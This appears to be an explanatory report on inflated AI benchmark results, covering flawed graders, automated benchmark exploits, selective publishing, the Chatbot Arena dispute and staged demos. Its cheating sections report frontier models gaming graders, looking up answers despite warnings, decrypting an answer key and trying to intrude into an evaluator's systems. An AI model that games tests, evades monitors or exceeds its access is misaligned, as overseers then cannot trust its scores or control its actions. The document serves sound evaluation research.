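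Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the benchmark implements it. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking an explicit rule or intending to deceive anyone.

### Where graders go wrong

The table sorts the weaknesses into five kinds. Most of the examples come from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) and *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The AlpacaEval result comes from a 2024 experiment cited in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026).

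| Weakness | How the score rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within reach | The agent finds the solution in its files or online | WebArena, a web-browsing test, exposed its own reference answers |
| No separation of agent and grader | The agent can alter the tests or their results | SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, let agents overwrite its test files |
| Loose matching | The grader accepts a wrong answer that contains the right words | WebArena's matching rules overstated performance by 5.2% |
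| Checks that ignore content | The grader checks something that can be true without the work | τ-bench gave credit to an agent that did nothing |
| Model judges that can be swayed | Text in the answer influences the model that judges it | A program that ignored the questions scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 |

Graders can also reject good work. OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a desktop computer, relied partly on websites that had changed since its creators wrote the checks. It therefore marked some correct actions as wrong and understated performance by 28 points, according to ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post about the same research as Zhu and colleagues' paper.

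### The agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader gives credit if and only if the agent has completed the task. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

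The best-known flaw is in the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. A good agent would look up the rule and refuse, leaving the booking unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the booking unchanged, and the grader counted that as success. An agent that did nothing but return empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, while one based on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, passed 35%.

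GPT-4o may still have been of some use at the job, since an agent that tries to help can make a wrong change and lose credit that an agent that does nothing would get. The total score doesn't distinguish a useless agent from a useful one that makes mistakes. On a test with 100 tasks, 38 of which reward doing nothing, an agent that scores 35 could have earned all of its points on those 38 tasks or all of them on the other 62. Publishing separate scores for the two groups of tasks would show where the points came from.

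An agent could also score 100% on SWE-Lancer without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its randomly generated test inputs missed many mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, and reduced its overestimate by 33 points.

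### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, described an agent designed to get the highest possible score on eight agent benchmarks without doing the work. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld.

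In May, Wang and colleagues, from the same group, published a paper on BenchJack, an automated auditor. It directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, find where the grader relies on something the tested agent controls, and build an attack to confirm the weakness. On nine of ten benchmarks, BenchJack's attacks received credit for more than 90% of the tasks. The nine included SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, all of which developers have used to promote their models. They also included OSWorld, where the April agent had reached only 73%, so tasks that resist one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

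These audits show that anyone who sets out to forge a score on these benchmarks can probably do it, but not that published scores are forged. BenchJack's attacks had to start from the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a test. But BenchJack had analyzed the grader's code beforehand to find an attack, whereas a model under test is normally told to do the task and may have no information about how the grader works.

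Evidence about a particular score has to come from the record of what the model did. For example, the developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's own history. If it would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61%.

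BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. Almost all the original attacks stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again, and the share of tasks it could attack fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% in these four, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero within three rounds, which means only that BenchJack found no further attacks. Wang and colleagues think patches are not enough for benchmarks that run the agent and the grader in the same process, and that these benchmarks need a new design.

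### Models that cheat without being asked

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, documented the problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task METR eventually found it in every run. METR thinks o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder and the wrapper was different.

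Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the cheating. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans for cheating and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, METR found that adding instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran a much larger study in 2026. They used 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which the player breaks into a system or decodes something to find a hidden string, the flag. Many of these exercises come from past competitions whose solutions are online. Each agent had a command line, programming tools and web search, and up to 30 minutes per challenge.

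The researchers ran 22 models on every challenge with three prompts. The baseline did not mention cheating. The standard warning told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe warning listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A model judge read the record of each run, and a program searched it for suspicious commands. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The runs produced 1,518 records, of which the researchers left out 23 because one model had mostly quit without trying.

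| | No warning | Standard warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solved, with no sign of cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Tasks on which the model tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

Without a warning, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between passed and solved tasks to cheating. They say GPT-5.4's score was inflated fivefold, because only two of its ten passes were legitimate.

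The other columns suggest that counting every cheated pass as a failure overstates the inflation. With the standard warning, GPT-5.4 passed 11 challenges, 9 of them cleanly. Without a warning, 8 of Claude Opus 4.8's 19 passes were clean, and with one, all 20 were. These models could evidently solve many of the challenges on which they had cheated. On average, the models solved 36% of the challenges when told to solve them honestly, so the original pass rate of 41.5% was perhaps 5 or 6 points too high.

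Even if the record shows no search for a solution, the model may not have worked it out. The challenges date from 2022 to 2024, so the model could have reproduced a published solution from its training data.

Calling this behaviour cheating is also debatable in the baseline runs, where the agent had a search tool and nobody had ruled out looking for solutions. Agents searched the web in 161 of the 167 baseline runs with cheating. Whether this counts as cheating hardly matters for the score, because a model that downloads the answer to a challenge has shown little hacking skill. It matters more for judging the model's honesty, for which the runs with warnings are better evidence. Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe warning. In seven cases the model mentioned the instruction before ignoring it.

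The severe warning cut web cheating from 161 runs to 25, but searches of the test system for the flag rose from 15 to 20. That increase is small, though seven of the models involved had not searched it without a warning. Each model had only one attempt at each challenge per prompt, and differences of up to four challenges between runs could easily be chance. Warnings may work better on some models than on others. They barely affected o3 in METR's test, but Kouremetis and colleagues cite a study in which stricter instructions reduced cheating on deliberately impossible coding tasks from over 85% to as little as 1%.

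### Why earlier estimates were so much lower

In 2025, CAISI had found that 0.3% of all its Cybench runs succeeded through cheating. The equivalent Dreadnode figure without a warning is far higher, at 78 of 506 runs, or 15.4%. Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes, so it shouldn't be compared with CAISI's figure. It can be compared with the result of another audit, known as Meerkat, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%, still far below Dreadnode's rate.

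The models are part of the explanation. In CAISI's records, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding Cybench solutions online, and many of the others were older and less capable agents. CAISI's agents also had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode provided a search tool. CAISI counted only confirmed successes and called its figure a lower bound. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the model had searched for the challenge by name, even if the search turned up nothing useful.

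Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that warnings built into other evaluations had suppressed cheating. That explanation doesn't fit CAISI's Cybench runs, because CAISI later acknowledged that it hadn't instructed models not to look up solutions.

The rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, 4.8% of runs succeeded through cheating, usually because the model knocked out the target server by brute force instead of using the specified vulnerability. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found one form of cheating, writing code that passes the tests without properly fixing the bug, in 0.2% of runs. All five cases came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was 1%. The other four models had no cases.

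*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's tasks come with explicit rules, and the figure lies between the 30.4% and 8.7% that Dreadnode measured for the same model with its two warnings. Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found that more capable models cheat more. Their results suggest that how a developer trains a model greatly affects how much it cheats.

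### Looking up answers during a test

Most of the cheating at Dreadnode involved looking things up, which is possible in any test with web access. New questions don't prevent this, because their answers may appear online after the model is trained but before it is tested. In a 2025 study that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, search agents found the correct answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that performance fell by about 15% without access to the site that hosted many of the benchmarks. If both figures come from the same tests, the 15% must refer to the affected questions, and the overall score would fall by only about half a percentage point.

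A more elaborate example involved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model inferred it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key.

According to the corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an improved check found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes in its best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the published score only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version, the check found 11 such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the system still got 8 right.

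### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to isolate the agent from both the grader and the answers. An evaluator can grade the work on a separate machine, restore the test files before running them, and remove anything that reveals the solution. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it now runs coding tests entirely offline and gives agents in security tests access only to software packages and a list of approved sites. These restrictions may make an agent look less capable than it would be at work, because real programmers and security researchers use the web.

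Isolation also has to withstand an agent that actively tries to get around it. AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and triggered a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

A much easier check is to run a null agent, which does nothing or gives the same answer every time. Benchmark creators can do this before release and investigate any credit the agent receives. They can also run a known correct solution, which should pass every task. These checks would have caught the fault in τ-bench, but not faults that take some skill to exploit. For example, an agent that does nothing fails SWE-bench, but BenchJack could forge a nearly perfect score on it.

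Evaluators can also read the transcripts, the full records of what the agents wrote and did. AISI does this by hand for all its published capability results. In larger studies, a model usually reads the transcripts first. In CAISI's experience, this works better if the model is given the intended solution and if several models review the same transcript. Dreadnode's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models in the study and had the second-lowest rate of cheating. The program and the human reviewer reduce the risk that it judged its own transcripts too leniently, but a model that wasn't in the study would have been a better judge.

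Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. The models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often their written reasoning did not discuss it. METR warns that if developers train models to avoid being caught by a monitor, the models may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard wrapper. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

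| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a reliable measure of the model's ability. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

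Four of the seven developers whose models Kouremetis and colleagues tested had evaluated cybersecurity skills, but none of the four reported checking the results for cheating. The researchers recommend reporting solved tasks separately from passed ones. Publishing both figures would give readers a range from a cautious estimate (the solved rate) to a generous one (the pass rate). An evaluator can narrow that range by closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with the 11 questions on BrowseComp.

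## Choosing which results and demonstrations to publish

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The published result is genuine, but readers don't see the others. A video of an AI agent completing a task has the same problem if nobody shows the failed attempts.

### The best of many

Suppose a developer measures N equally good variants of a model, and each measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will on average be too high by

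**e(N) × σ**

where e(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for 10 variants and 2.0 for 27. This gain is an illusion, since all the variants are equally good.

Real variants usually differ, so picking the best score also tends to pick a better model. If their true quality varies with standard deviation τ, the expected lead of the best score over the average splits into two parts:

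**real gain = e(N) × τ² ÷ √(σ² + τ²)**

**illusory gain = e(N) × σ² ÷ √(σ² + τ²)**

The table assumes a measurement error of 10 points. In the last two columns, the variants' true quality also varies by 10 points.

| Variants tested | Illusory gain, equal variants | Illusory gain, differing variants | Real gain, differing variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
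| 50 | 22 | 16 | 16 |

Retesting the chosen variant on fresh data removes the illusory gain and leaves the real one. A rival that tested only one variant gets neither gain.

Even when every developer submits a single model, the model at the top of a leaderboard is usually there partly by chance. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they took the results of 173 systems on 500 tasks, drew 268 tasks at random thousands of times, and ranked the systems again on each draw. Then they measured how much higher each draw's winner scored on that draw than on the full test, and scaled the average difference down to suit a test of 500 tasks.

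By this method, the two leaders' tied score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. On the other benchmarks, the top score was inflated by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

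The correction can only use results that reached the leaderboard. If a developer tested 27 variants in private and submitted one, the leaderboard data contain no trace of the other 26.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-documented dispute about private selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard's operators then convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of pairwise contests. On the scale that Arena uses, which comes from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

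**1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))**

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their contests, and one rated 17 points above wins about 52%. A program fits all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be compared through shared opponents even if they have never been paired.

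The method assumes that the votes on each model are a fair sample of how it performs. A developer violates that assumption by testing several variants and publishing the one with the luckiest score.

### Private variants and unequal data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 battles of their own in early 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing under false names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43.

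Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and submits its own models to Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. They could not see the private variants' scores, so nobody outside Arena and Meta knows how much Meta gained by choosing among its 27 variants.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing several variants, but their paper describes the result in two ways. In one passage, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. If the variants were equally good, measurement error would have to be about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Actual errors on Arena are far smaller, so the simulated gains seem to come mostly from real differences in quality between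 variants, and the researchers chose the size of those differences.

Their experiments on the live leaderboard are more informative. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. A developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

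Private testing also gives developers data. Every battle sends a user's prompt to the competing models, and a company that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

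Past prompts are useful because users repeat them. In a sample of prompts Cohere received, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To test what a developer could gain, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

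| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve general knowledge. This resembles the effect of practising on a benchmark's format, except that Arena data reflects what visitors to one website ask and like. A model judged the answers in place of human voters, so the size of the gain on Arena itself is unknown.

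### Length, style and the Llama 4 variant

What visitors like is partly length. In 2024, Arena's operators, then called LMSYS, wondered why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added differences in style to the Bradley–Terry calculation, so that a vote could depend on the models' strength and also on the look of the two replies. For length, they used

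**(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)**

so that 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. They treated headings, lists and bold type in the same way.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold type. After adjustment for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The correction may sometimes go too far, because a longer answer can be better, for example when it shows the steps of a calculation. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

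A developer can train a model to write what Arena voters prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which put Maverick in second place. People could only download a different version, and testers soon noticed that it behaved differently.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its replies were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. It then tested the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth when Arena corrected for style, and that the downloadable version ranked 32nd. The correction covers only length and a few kinds of formatting, so it could easily fail to remove the effect of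 a cheerful tone. The Decoder also warned that many of the models' scores were close together, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experimented with many variants, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, which also notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. The label was accurate, but it didn't say that the score belonged to a model customers couldn't get. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test sets, and blamed the uneven quality on early technical problems.

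In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. By then LeCun strongly disagreed with Meta's leadership. He also said he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His statement still fits the public record on Arena, but it is weaker evidence about Llama 4's other benchmarks.

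### Arena's reply and its later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the study. It objects that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had picked, which is correct. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this. A rating based on 3,000 evenly matched battles has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would be rated about 14 points too high. With only 1,000 votes, which Arena treats as the minimum, the best of 27 would be rated about 22 points too high.

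LMArena also argued that the bias vanishes as new votes come in. It does, but only gradually if the old votes stay in the calculation. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 5 points too high after 3,000 more, when the launch and its press coverage are already over.

The dispute over data access was mostly about definitions. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard and criticized the researchers for reporting 8.8%. But the study's figure of roughly 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

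The two sides disagree most about whether private testing is a problem. LMArena says that any developer may submit as many variants as its system can handle, that it has published its policy since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is good for users. In an earlier statement quoted by The Decoder, it said it was "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit people's preferences. That is a fair defence of the real improvement from testing, as long as the public gets the winning variant, but it doesn't justify publishing that variant's score from the same votes that selected it. A company with 27 candidates can also benefit much more from the open policy than a company with one.

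Arena has since made several changes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025, it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and improved the weighting that keeps frequently shown models from counting too much. In September 2025, it began filtering out users with abnormal voting patterns and marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model privately, until enough new votes arrived after release. Arena also shows a range of plausible ranks beside each rank.

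The rules on what a developer may submit are stricter too. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. This addresses the Llama 4 problem directly. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers choose a system prompt for public models. The October version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes that permission.

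The table compares the study's five recommendations with the October 2026 rules.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer sees private results |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
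| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty, without favouring big companies | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| List every retired model | A public list |

A developer can still test many variants and keep all but one secret. Arena now temporarily warns readers about the illusory part of the score gain, but it doesn't tell them how many variants the developer tried.

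### Which benchmarks, items and settings appear

A launch table gives developers more freedom than Arena does, because they choose the tests themselves. Machine-learning researchers have known for years how misleading this can be. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately empty method that beat a standard one on all 20 datasets in its table, because the researchers had picked those 20 from a large archive. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two well-known algorithms on 66 datasets. One was better on average, but choosing the datasets selectively could make the other look better.

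It is often hard to tell why a benchmark is missing from a table. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Those tests no longer separate the best models, which is a good reason to drop them. But Indian models have their strongest results on these tests, so leaving them out makes comparison harder. The paper points out that a developer could equally omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

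*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for selective reporting across the industry by estimating models' general ability separately from 9 benchmarks that leading companies had quoted in public and 10 that they had not. If companies trained for the quoted tests or reported them selectively, models' estimated ability should be higher on those. The difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that launch tables are wildly unrepresentative, but with so few benchmarks the test could have detected only a large effect, and an average across companies could hide heavy selection by one of them.

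Developers can also choose which of a benchmark's tasks to count. Reiter (2025), a researcher in language generation, complained that OpenAI and other large developers adjust the rules even of well-designed benchmarks, and named SWE-bench as one he respected. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI explained in a note that it had used 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own systems. GPT-5's score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23, so the comparison doesn't show which model was ahead.

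Developers who compare their models with rivals choose the prompt, wrapper and effort level, as in the launch tables of September 2026. Outsiders who rerun a test with their own settings sometimes get lower scores than the developer did. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an early Gemini model that scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's report and 65.22% in an outside test, both with five worked examples. Both figures could be correct, because the details of a prompt can greatly affect the score.

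### Scores for a model nobody can buy

Like Llama 4, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was released in a different version from the one behind its headline score. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models scored below 2%, and said that this result used a lot of computing. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested the public version and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger wrapper or more computing. The two tests also used different selections of problems.

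The ARC Prize organisers saw a similar difference. The December version of o3 had scored 75.7% on their first set of grid puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The released version scored 53% at medium effort. OpenAI said it had optimised the released model for everyday use and speed. For four months, the only published scores came from a system that differed from the released product in ways readers couldn't assess. The December result was real, though, and later models have far surpassed it.

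Internal benchmarks are even harder to check. Ganhotra lists three from 2026. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without giving results for other companies' models or explaining how it built the test. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 with its predecessor on an internal coding evaluation. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, led the announcement of its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench.

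Internal tests can resemble the work of a company's customers more closely than a public benchmark does, and nobody outside the company can train on questions it keeps private. But the company writes the test, runs it and then decides whether to publish the results. If it has twenty internal tests, it can report only the two with the most improved scores. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by inspecting the tasks and grading a sample of answers, without making the questions public.

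### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a benchmark with one item, usually chosen after the developer knows the result. If an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

**1 − 0.95^50 = 92%**

so a company with a few days to spare can almost certainly film an agent doing something it fails to do 19 times out of 20. (Retries inside a wrapper follow the same formula, but a customer can use the wrapper and can't use the film crew's patience.) Even an honest single attempt says little about reliability. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any success rate above 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to 74%.

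A demonstration proves that something can happen, which is sometimes all anyone needs to know. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked is valid even if the model failed a thousand times first, and one successful break-in shows that a system is insecure. But a customer who wants an agent to handle refunds every day needs to know its success rate.

A demonstration supports even a weak conclusion about a model only if it happened as shown. In December 2023, Google published a video in which Gemini appeared to talk with a person in real time about drawings and objects on a table. Google confirmed to Bloomberg that its staff had used still images and written prompts, and had added the voice later. Google's technical post showed that some of these prompts gave Gemini more help than the lines spoken in the video. For example, Gemini seemed to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from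 hand movements, but it had received three pictures and a hint that this was a game. Google did state in the video's description that it had reduced delays and shortened replies. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the prompts and outputs were real, and that the video illustrated what developers might build.

Cognition, a start-up, introduced its coding agent Devin in March 2024 with a video that appeared to show it completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel, compared the video with the job advertisement. He found that the customer had asked for instructions for setting up a model on Amazon's cloud service, which Devin did not deliver, and that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. Cognition had also published a much more informative result, a score of 13.86% on a random quarter of the original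 SWE-bench. In January 2025, researchers at the company Answer.AI described all 20 tasks they had given Devin, of which 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. Twenty tasks are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, but readers could see how Devin had failed.

In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that listing a problem as "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Weil deleted the post. The search was useful, and later models did solve open Erdős problems, but this demonstration showed only that GPT-5 could find published solutions.

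In January 2026, Cursor reported that AI agents had worked for about a week and written a web browser from scratch, with more than a million lines of code. Its chief executive said that it "kind of" worked. Programmers who downloaded the code found that they couldn't build it, and that it relied on existing libraries for some important parts. Cursor fixed the build within days, and outsiders could then open real web pages in the browser, with visible faults. This correction was possible because Cursor had published the code and not just a video.

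A month later, Anthropic described a similar project in more detail. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that could build the Linux operating system. Anthropic released the code and reported the cost, about $20,000, and the number of sessions, nearly 2,000. It also acknowledged that the compiler relied on another compiler for one step of starting Linux on common PCs, and that the programs it produced ran slowly. These details let readers judge what the agents had achieved and roughly what a similar attempt would cost.

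### What a developer would have to disclose

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would require a record to accompany every score. For a coding benchmark, the record would describe how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed. It would also list any details that the tests require but the tasks don't state, the precautions against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If the benchmark has a cleaner subset, the record would include a second score for that subset. Ganhotra wants the same for internal benchmarks.

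A developer could fully document a perfect benchmark and still publish only the best of 27 results on it. To expose that kind of selection, the documentation should also include the number of variants and attempts, the score of each, the benchmarks that the developer ran but left out, and whether the tested version is the one on sale. For a demonstration, it should include the number of tries, any human help or editing, and some of the failures.

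Readers could roughly correct a reported score if they knew just the number of attempts. Suppose a company reports 74% as the best of ten similar variants, and each score has an independent error of about 1.5 points. The reported score is then probably up to 2.3 points too high. If the company also gave the average of the ten, readers could see how far the best score was above the others.

Companies may object that publishing the scores of unreleased variants would reveal their plans, and outsiders can't easily check how many private runs a developer made on its own computers. The second problem doesn't arise when a leaderboard runs the tests. Arena, for example, already has every private result, so it could print the number of variants tested beside each rating without naming any of them.

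## Why one overall score misleads about a particular job

Even a score achieved without leaked tests, tuned prompts or lucky selection can be a poor guide for a particular buyer. An overall score averages results on many kinds of task, and few buyers need those tasks in the same proportions.

### An average is a choice of weights

Suppose two models take five tests, and a firm wants one of them mostly for reading long documents.

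| Test | Model A | Model B | Share of the firm's workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 80 | 10% |
| Maths | 95 | 80 | 0% |
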